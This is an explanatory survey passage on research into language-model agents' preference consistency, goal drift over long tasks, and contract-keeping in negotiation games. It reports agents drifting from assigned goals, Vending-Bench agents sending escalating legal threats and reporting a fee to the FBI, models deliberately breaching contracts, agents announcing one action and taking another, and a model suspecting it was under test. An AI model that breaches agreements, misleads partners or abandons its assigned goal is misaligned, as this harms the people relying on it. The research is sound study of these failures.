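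Suppose Gemma 2 can choose between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The fitted figures imply that it picks the riskier portfolio 33% of the time under the original wording, 44% with the list and 56% with the neutral wording. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would pick the riskier portfolio only under the neutral wording.

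The experiment also suggests that further training can reduce incoherence. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to follow the formula, one with a β of 0.0001 and the other with a β of 0.0045. On new questions, the models' choices gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456, and the effect of position almost disappeared. The first model produced no cycles, but the second still produced them in 5 of 120 sets. Training can thus give a model something close to an evaluative commitment, in this case a weight on risk that it applies in each new conversation.

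When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their thinking before choosing, the effect of an option's position on the choice grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, coming first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without reasoning and by about 14 with it.

### Shopping agents

Real agents choose among options with many features, often on pages that someone designed to influence them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials in a simulated online shop. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs, wrote out its reasoning, and put one in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a nudge to one page, such as a line calling the product a best seller or an expert's top pick. They also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same pairs.

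The table lists how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for five of the models and for people. A negative number means the feature made the choice less likely.

| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
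| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Most models tended to choose the higher-rated product. When Cherep and colleagues paired products with equal ratings, price mattered far more, and a lower price raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 75.5 percentage points. When prices were equal too, a nudge shifted GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 55.9.

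These numbers are much larger than the human ones, but they don't by themselves indicate unsteady preferences. An agent that always goes by rating, then by price, then by recommendations has a fixed ranking without cycles. It may be more consistent than a person who weighs these factors differently each time. The effects of order are harder to reconcile with steady preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always took the first product it saw, so its choices depended almost entirely on how the tabs were arranged.

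A sentence about the user could change these priorities. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed the nudge almost every time, but the nudge had almost no effect when they were told that the user did not trust experts. A user can therefore supply a ranking that the model's weights do not determine, and it will guide later choices for as long as it stays in the context.

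### Fairness and patience

Presenting a problem differently can change a model's choice even if the payoffs stay the same. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve, tests ten models with public weights in the dictator game, in which one player offers the other a share of a sum of money and keeps everything if the other refuses. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing, but most models offered close to half, whatever the sum.

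Some models' offers varied widely with the role the prompt gave them. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6% when it was advising the player. It offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it as the player, and about 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and then assigned it the player's role. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, the offers moved towards zero.

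A change of this kind is not always inconsistent. A person may reasonably share a windfall with a stranger and still refuse to give a bank a discount. The models' explanations also mentioned published research on such games, so some of the equal splits may reflect accounts of human play in their training data. The difference between Mistral's two roles as a player is harder to explain this way, because the game and the parties were the same in both.

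To measure patience, Cook and colleagues used a job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. If she accepts, she earns that wage every day from then on. The lowest wage she accepts reveals her discount factor, the daily multiplier k in exponential discounting. Suppose that the benefit is 50 and that every offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200. A job at 100 is then worth 100/(1 − k). If W is the value of waiting for a job at 200, then

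W = 50 + k × (½ × 200/(1 − k) + ½ × W).

The two values are equal when k is 0.5, so a worker who turns down 100 must have a discount factor above 0.5. The actual prompts used a wider range of wages and a daily chance that the worker would die.

Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a clear cutoff wage almost every time, rejecting offers below it and accepting offers above it. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted nearly every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes took a job that paid less than the benefit. Two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary version.

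Where the answers allowed an estimate, the average daily discount factors were generally between 0.2 and 0.8. Even a factor of 0.8, which reduces the value of a reward ten days away to about 11% of its full value, implies far less patience than people usually have. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and wording. Presenting the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered it for Phi 4 by 0.38.

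Impatience is only one possible reason for these low numbers. A model that miscalculates the value of waiting will also accept an offer too soon, and taking a job that pays less than the benefit looks more like a mistake than a preference. Cook and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT models chose very consistently when dividing money over time, so the difficulty of the job search may account for some of the variation.

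The job search also cannot reveal reversals like the one that made the woman in the earlier example swap her claim to the 50 and then swap back, because the method assumes exponential discounting, which rules them out. A direct test would ask a model to choose between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13, once with the prompt set on day 0 and once with it set on day 9. The date is just part of the prompt, so a researcher could run both versions within minutes.

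### From single choices to a series of offers

A model's single choices can show whether a dealer could exploit its preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, preference cycles were rare enough that a dealer would usually have trouble finding one. He might do better with two portfolios that a model has little preference between. If the model favors whichever is listed first, he could list the one he is selling first and charge a fee too small to change the choice. He could then sell the original portfolio back in the same way, for another small fee.

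Single choices don't show whether this would work over a whole series. Within one conversation, the model would see that it was buying back what it had just sold, and might refuse. Drift or pressure could also change its choices over a long exchange. Single choices don't show how far ahead a model looks, either. A myopic candidate and a sophisticated one can rank the three job contracts identically, but only the sophisticated one pays the bribe in the upfront pump.

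Buchanan and Foster warn that a model with cyclic preferences could lose its user's money to a money pump, but neither they, Cook and colleagues, nor Cherep and colleagues ran one. To run one on a current model, a researcher would give it something to trade and the full list of offers in advance, then record whether it pays for something it could have kept. Repeating the series with each offer in a new conversation would separate the effect of the model's preferences from the effect of having no record of its earlier choices. Swapping the order of the options would show how much of any loss came from their position.

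## Keeping to a goal over a long task

An agent that manages a portfolio or a shop makes hundreds of choices in a row, and the text it works from fills up with its own past actions and other people's messages. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal "goal drift". This can look like dynamic inconsistency, because the agent abandons its original plan, but it can have simpler causes. The text may no longer include the goal, or the agent may be copying the most common kind of action in the text.

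### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage a fictional firm's stock portfolio (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text) set one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each goal required buying from a different group of stocks. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received new prices and could trade.

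The agent also received news and emails that favored the other goal. If its goal was to cut emissions, it might read that competitors were earning more, or that a pension fund was unhappy with its returns. No message directly told it to change its goal. Once it had bought the wrong stocks, it saw articles praising the firm's strategy.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

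When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. After 30 steps, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the goal. If the firm's stakeholders tell an agent that they care about emissions, it might reasonably conclude that the firm does not want profit regardless of emissions, which would be a response to new evidence rather than dynamic inconsistency.

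A second test left less room for interpretation. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, never buying the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and filled about 90,000 tokens. But in the hardest version, which combined the longest first phase with pressure, it scored 0.72 on a separate measure of how much of the portfolio the agent wrongly left unsold. GPT-4o mini did worst, drifting substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. When asked at the end what its goal was, it usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two.

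### Copying the transcript

Judged by behavior alone, the second test seems to show dynamic inconsistency, since the agent had the plan from the start and then did not carry it out. Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what was in the text before the switch:

- They replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the main problem was not that the goal was too far back in the text.
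- They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these the text contained, the worse the agent followed its instructions afterwards.
- They deleted the history but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase.

Arike and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copied the pattern of their earlier actions, though they call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive. If so, the agent resembles the driver who turns towards the office on a Saturday out of habit. Forgetting does not explain the results, because the goal stayed in the text throughout. A change in preferences like the saver's is also a poor explanation, because an agent with the same instructions and stocks did better when it could not see its past trades.

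Other agents may drift for other reasons. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score cannot show which failure occurred, and distinguishes two kinds. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the later text. In "binding drift", the later text still contains the goal and the things it concerns, but the model no longer connects them. Restating the goal would help with commitment drift but might not help with binding drift.

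### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test on newer models, including the 2025 models GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used an explicit prompt and a score that could return to zero if the agent corrected its portfolio. Under 30 steps of pressure, the scores of all models except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero.

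The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. In the hardest test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and kept pursuing it for 10 more after it should have switched. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others identified the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited.

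The effect depended on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in an emergency room. The agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models recovered much better than they had in the stock market. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but the emergency-room runs also differed in length and in the values at stake.

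An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. An agent that copies its past actions can therefore seem committed to its goal until the goal changes, and then seem to drift from it.

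### Waiting for the second marshmallow

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested whether agents would wait for a larger reward, using a version of the marshmallow test, a well-known experiment with children. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting. If it waited to the end, it got two. The researchers ran the test 84,540 times with models from eight families, mostly small or older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini.

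The survival curves show the share of agents still waiting after each step. On average across the experimental conditions, 6.2% ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity and 17.6% did so before the end. After the first step, the average risk was about 0.7% per step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ate the marshmallow mostly at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of higher risk near the end.

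Bogdanov and colleagues varied three conditions:

- **Company.** In the public condition, agents could see what their peers had chosen, but no overseer watched them. This had almost no effect, with 82.7% waiting to the end in public and 82.2% in private.
- **Persona.** At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for those playing an elderly person. Agents that the prompt described as craving marshmallows also gave in more. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every agent waited.
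- **Deliberation.** Requiring agents to ask themselves questions before deciding raised the odds of eating by about 10%.

Personas make the failures harder to interpret, because an agent that eats the marshmallow while playing a hungry child may be following its instructions well.

Bogdanov and colleagues also sorted the reasons agents gave just before eating. Impulse or craving accounted for 37%, weighing costs against benefits for 34%, and fatigue for 11%. Impulse was the most common reason in the first few steps. In the last six steps, cost-benefit reasoning rose to 42% and fatigue to 20%. In public, 5% of agents cited what their peers had done.

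The impulsive reasons fit myopic choice, in which an agent compares one marshmallow now with none now. Fatigue fits naive choice, since the agent set out to wait without foreseeing that it would tire. A sophisticated agent would have foreseen this and eaten the marshmallow immediately, and a resolute agent would have waited to the end. Weighing costs and benefits could fit any model except resolute choice, because the other agents might all do it again at each step.

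Impatience alone can explain the earliest failures but not the late ones. Under the discount formula from the earlier example, two marshmallows in 20 steps are worth 2/21, or about 0.1, so it would be consistent for the agent to eat the one it has immediately. But the larger reward gets closer with every step. If an agent that cares only about the size and delay of its rewards is willing to wait 20 steps for two marshmallows, it should be even more willing to wait three steps.

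Chance could explain some late failures. If a model chooses to wait with 99% probability at every step, independently of its earlier choices, it gets through all 20 steps only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Over 200 steps, this falls to 13%. An agent that decides afresh at each turn can therefore fail at a long task even though its preferences never change and it almost always makes the right choice.

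The agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models probably learned how people write about self-control and do not get tired. Among agents that failed, those whose explanations contained more words such as "because" and "however" also contradicted themselves more often, but the rates were low (1.9% in the top quarter and 0.4% in the bottom).

### Runs that never recover

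An agent can keep its goal and still fail because it holds on to a false belief. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The models had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in final assets over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476.

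The collapses usually began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It got an error when it tried to stock the machine. It could have waited a few hours or checked its inventory again, but it looked for another explanation. In one run, Sonnet decided the business had failed and declared it closed. It then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and answered every further prompt by insisting the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced that a supplier had cheated it, sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

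These agents were not dynamically inconsistent, and in one respect they were too consistent. A mistake led Sonnet to conclude early on that the business was dead, and it carried both the mistake and the conclusion into later turns. Bogdanov and colleagues cite simulations by Laban and others, also from 2025, as further evidence that errors can compound over a conversation. Agents can recover, however. After hundreds of despairing messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread a delivery email, noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine, and began selling again.

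Recent models rarely seem to break down like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, which also made the original test, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second in September with $14,428, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

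A mistaken or unhelpful belief can still affect a whole run without causing a collapse. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came only twelfth in November. The model suspected all year, correctly, that it was taking a test, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The report does not establish that the suspicion caused this timid trading.

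### What each remedy supplies

These failures call for different remedies, and most remedies still depend on the model to use what they supply.

| Remedy | What it supplies | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Restated goal | A clearer statement of what to pursue | Giving it more weight than the rest of the text |
| Written plan | The steps, and when to change course | Noticing when to act, and acting |
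| Memory files | A record of facts and decisions | Reading the record and correcting its errors |
| Outside constraint | A limit that another program enforces | Choosing well within the limit |

Stating the goal more clearly is the best-supported remedy, at least when the problem is ambiguity. It nearly eliminated drift under pressure in the first stock-trading test. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini recovered fully after a takeover only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The same change made little difference to most other models. Both experiments clarified the instructions at the start, so they do not show whether repeating the goal during a task would help.

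The test in which agents had to switch goals shows the limits of a written plan. The prompt described both phases and told the agent to sell its old stocks, yet most models failed to follow these instructions after a long first phase. Models may do better if they keep referring to the plan. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a transcript by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have reasoned more about the goal. Sonnet drifted more when it continued a transcript by GPT-4o mini. However, most of these differences were not statistically significant.

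Memory files help only if the agent consults them. In the original Vending-Bench, agents could see the last 30,000 tokens of their history and save notes elsewhere. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens instead of 30,000. Running out of space does not explain why agents stopped selling, since on average Sonnet stopped 51 days after its visible history had filled up and Haiku stopped 24 days before its history filled up. Vending-Bench 2 added better tools for notes and reminders, but the models also improved, so the higher scores do not show how much the tools helped.

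Removing part of an agent's record can help more than adding to it. Agents in the stock-trading test did better after Arike and colleagues deleted the agents' history, because they had no past trades to copy. A designer could regularly restart an agent with only its goal, its current holdings and a short list of decisions. The designer would have to choose the list carefully. An agent with preferential gaps, for example, needs to know which options it has given up, and a false entry such as "the business has closed" would survive the restart.

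An outside constraint works even if the model ignores its instructions, as the ropes did for Ulysses. For example, a trading program could refuse to buy high-emission stocks once the fund had reached its target size. None of these experiments compared agents with and without such a constraint, but their results suggest two limits. First, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying new ones, so the program would also have to sell the old stocks itself. Second, blocking an action does not correct the belief behind it. The vending-machine simulation already prevented agents from stocking goods that had not arrived, and the resulting error messages set off the collapses.

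## Negotiating and keeping agreements

An agent working alone can fail by copying its own past actions or holding on to a mistake. When it bargains, its results also depend on what others expect it to do later. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by binding himself, because the other side must then respond to a position he can't change. Commitment can therefore help even an agent with coherent preferences and accurate foresight, as it would help Parfit's traveler in the desert.

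### A surcharge after payment

Suppose a buyer values a finished job at 100 and pays 60 for it in advance. The seller then threatens to walk away unless the buyer pays another 60. Delivering would cost the seller 10 and walking away would cost it 20 in lost reputation, so a buyer who knew these costs could treat the threat as a bluff. To make the threat credible, the seller has to commit to it, for example by setting its software to cancel the job unless the money arrives.

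```
Node 1 (buyer)
 ├─ decline ──> buyer 0, seller 0
 └─ pay 60 ──> Node 2 (seller)
                ├─ deliver ──> buyer 40, seller 50
                └─ demand 60 more, with automatic cancellation ──> Node 3 (buyer)
                     ├─ pay ─────> buyer −20, seller 110
                     └─ refuse ──> buyer −60, seller 40
```

A myopic buyer pays 60 for something worth 100, then pays a surcharge of another 60, for a total of 120. A naive buyer may plan to refuse any surcharge, but at node 3 it pays too, because paying leaves it 40 better off than refusing.

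A sophisticated buyer foresees that it would pay at node 3 and that the seller would therefore make the demand. So it declines the deal and misses a possible gain of 40, while the seller misses a gain of 50.

If the seller knows that the buyer is resolute and would refuse to pay more, it delivers, because it gets 50 for delivering and only 40 if the job is cancelled. The seller might still ask for more money without binding itself, but the buyer refuses and gets the job done for 60.

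This changes if the seller is unsure whether the buyer would refuse. If the seller thinks the probability of refusal is p, demanding the surcharge earns it 110(1 − p) + 40p on average, compared with 50 for delivering. The demand is the better choice unless p is above 6/7, or about 86%. With a surcharge of only 10, the threshold falls to 50%, because the seller gains less if the buyer pays but still loses the same amount if the buyer refuses.

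| Buyer | Result | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | Gets the job for 120 | −20 | 110 |
| Sophisticated | Declines the deal | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute, and the seller knows it | Gets the job for 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Resolute, but the seller expects it to give in | Pays 60 and gets nothing | −60 | 40 |

A buyer is thus worse off with resolve that nobody believes in than with no resolve. Before paying anything, a buyer that can keep to a plan should check whether the seller will believe that it will do so. Announcing its resolve is not enough, because a buyer that would give in has the same reason to make that announcement. A record of past refusals would be better evidence, as would code that the seller can inspect.

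An enforceable contract can also protect the buyer. Suppose a court would make the seller pay more than 40 in damages for cancelling. The buyer would then do better to refuse the surcharge and sue than to pay it. The seller foresees this and delivers. The buyer needs no resolve, and the seller needs to know only the law. Payment on completion would also protect the buyer, but the seller could then finish the job and never get paid.

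### Contracts that the parties can reopen

A contract offers less protection if one party can later set it aside and propose new terms. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine, which creates what economists call the hold-up problem. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000 and the seller will accept, because refusing would leave it with nothing.

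The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the machine. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. The amounts in that experiment were in euros and a thousand times smaller, so adapting cost €8 and the contract price was €15.

| Contract | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the buyer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of 15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
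| Buyer may buy at 15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at 15,000 or offer its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents reasoned by backward induction, like sophisticated choosers. One seller explained that "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0". It was right about the buyers, since none offered more than $1,000 when Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents what they would pay for a machine that the seller had already adapted. Sellers adapted just as often without the instruction to maximize profit. When the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting only added a cost, no seller adapted, which shows that the agents were not simply adapting whenever they saw a binding option.

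Under the last contract in the table, the buyer typically got the unadapted machine for almost nothing and gained about $10,000, while the seller gained almost nothing. If the buyer could have committed to paying between $8,000 and $12,000 for an adapted machine, both would have done better. People often cooperated without any such guarantee. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract price gave them a sense of what each side was entitled to, which may have worked as a weak commitment. The agents played each game only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

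Wyse, Bustos and colleagues argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that promises between AI agents may be especially weak, because people can start and stop agents at will and an agent may have no lasting reputation. In their board game, two agents may need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. They can promise to supply the chips for each other's moves, but either can later break its promise. In other versions, the agents first negotiate a contract, and a program then makes the agreed transfers automatically. The researchers found that such contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

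### Performing a contract that nobody enforces

Many agreements are too vague or too small to enforce. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test of whether agents negotiate good contracts and whether they keep them.

In the first stage, a customer and a caterer exchange messages for up to 50 rounds to settle the prices of pizza, pasta and soup, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule. In the second stage, they carry out the contract over 11 weeks, which alternate between payment and production, and they cannot talk or renegotiate. Ingredient prices may vary, orders may arrive incomplete and stock may spoil, and only the caterer sees this. The six versions of the game differ in how uncertain supplies are, how much money the caterer starts with and how much the customer values the food.

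Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings of customer and caterer, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, every pairing agreed on contracts that should on average leave both sides better off than no deal. Only seven of the nine pairings did so in one of the two highly uncertain versions, and only three did in the other. A simple program that opens with a high demand and gradually concedes could find mutually beneficial contracts even in those two versions. The agents added clauses about what would happen if a delivery fell short only when the prompt encouraged it, and these clauses did little to make the contracts more reliable.

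For the second stage, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote three programs to serve as opponents and standards of comparison:

- The **complier** does the best it can for itself while keeping the contract, on the assumption that the other side will keep it too.
- The **exploiter** takes advantage of a partner that complies whatever happens. As a caterer it delivers nothing, and as a customer it pays nothing.
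- The **conditional complier** keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops paying or delivering.

The models carried out 180 ready-made contracts with these programs. The table shows how often each model broke the contract with a conditional complier that had not broken it first. It also shows how much more or less each model earned than a conditional complier would have in the same role, which is about 344 as customer and 49 as caterer.

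| Model | Breaches as customer | Difference in utility | Breaches as caterer | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | +3.3 | 41.7% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | +12.1 | 16.1% | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | +22.3 | 28.9% | +5.7 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. As a caterer in one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. The models broke easy contracts about as consistently as hard ones, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

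The models were much harder to exploit. When an exploiter broke the contract first, the models stopped cooperating at some point in at least 89.5% of games. Claude Opus 5 was sometimes slow to react, and as a caterer it lost 19.6 on average before it stopped cooperating.

Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompt included an instruction not to break the contract unilaterally, or a warning that agents who did so might lose future contracts with the same partner. When the prompt included both messages, the customers' utility fell towards the conditional complier's level, and the caterers' fell well below it.

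This experiment could measure what an agent loses by keeping a contract, but not what it gains by being trustworthy. The terms were already fixed and the partner could not see the agent's instructions, so the agent could not get better terms by promising to comply. The agents also had not negotiated the contracts themselves. Each started fresh with the text of a contract, and might have behaved differently if it could have read its own earlier promises.

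### When resolve makes compliance pay

Sajja and Zimmermann also prove that a resolute agent can have reason to keep a contract in a single deal, with no court and no future business at stake. In the simplest case, one party decides whether to accept a contract and will keep it if it does. The resolute party has decided beforehand whether to comply or exploit. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Both parties prefer a contract that both keep to no deal.
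- Exploitation leaves its victim worse off than no deal.
- The party that decides whether to accept knows which plan the other has adopted.

If the resolute party plans to exploit the other, the other foresees this and rejects the contract. If it plans to comply, the other accepts and both gain. Complying is therefore the better plan, even though the resolute party could gain more by breaking the contract once the other has accepted. In the surcharge example, a seller known to be resolved against raising the price earns 50, while one that remains free to raise it earns nothing from a sophisticated buyer.

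A second proof covers partners that might also cheat. It shows that the resolute party should comply conditionally, stopping if its partner breaks the contract. The partner then has a reason to accept the contract, because the resolute party is willing to comply, and a reason not to break it, because the resolute party would stop. Both proofs assume that an agent can treat its own plan as binding, and neither settles the philosophical dispute over whether it should.

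The argument can fail in several ways, for example when the breach is too small to deter the partner. If the seller plans a surcharge of 30 instead of 60, a sophisticated buyer foresees it but still accepts, because it gains 10. The seller then earns 80 instead of 50, so it would not profit from resolving to keep the original price.

A breach may also come too late to punish. When GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the final payment, the caterer had no services left to withhold in response. The caterer would have rejected the contract if it had known of the plan at the outset and the missing payment had been large enough. Neither the risk of retaliation nor the risk of rejection deters a breach that is both small and late.

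Finally, the partner may not know the agent's plan. An agent that seems trustworthy and then exploits its partner does better than one that complies. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that past conduct may reveal an agent's plan, and that one AI agent may be able to simulate another.

Repeated dealings can deter small and late breaches as well. Suppose the buyer would never hire the seller again after a surcharge, and the seller values each future job at a fraction δ of the one before it. Keeping the price is worth 50/(1 − δ) to the seller, while a surcharge of 60 earns it 110 once, so keeping the price is at least as good when δ is 6/11 (about 55%) or more. For a surcharge of 30, δ needs to be only 3/8. This requires the buyer to notice every breach and recognize the seller next time.

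### Announcements that others may believe

Agents often tell one another what they will do without making a binding agreement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied such announcements in groups of five agents playing ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others in turn, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted them. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

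The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The numbers in brackets give the share of these departures that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
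| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering so that others need not | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Joint work that rewards the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

An agent that planned to depart from its announcement was not dynamically inconsistent, because it did what it had privately decided to do. GPT-5.2 seldom planned its departures in the volunteering game, but it had heard the other agents' announcements before it acted and may have been responding to them.

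The prompts may have encouraged some of the planned departures, because they told each agent to maximize its outcome and asked each agent separately what it intended to do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues also caution that the private plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, and that the rates are not estimates for agents in everyday use.

Agents can break their announcements without harming anyone. In the restaurant game, a cheap meal is worth $5 to the diner and costs $2, while an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. With the bill split five ways, ordering the expensive meal adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share. Each diner therefore gains by ordering it, but if all do so, they each end up with $2 instead of the $3 they would get from cheap meals. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and earned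 $2.99 on average. The GPT agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and earned $2.

In mixed groups, some agents earned much less than others. A single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT agents earned $0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, as if announcements were commitments, while the other models acted as if announcements were not binding. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, even though it had already heard the others' announcements. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so Llama did not learn to protect itself.

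When Claude and GPT agents played together, they stopped misleading one another but did not become more cooperative. At first, they mostly announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only $2 each.

Unequal payoffs alone do not prove that one agent exploited another. In the bar game, agents who go to the bar earn $10 if it is less than half full, and those who stay home earn nothing. A lone Claude agent that spoke last among four Llama agents averaged $8.55, while the Llama agents earned about $0.04. But groups made up only of Llama agents also earned almost nothing because they nearly always stayed home, so Claude was using room at the bar that the Llama agents had left empty.

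### Agents that buy and sell for people

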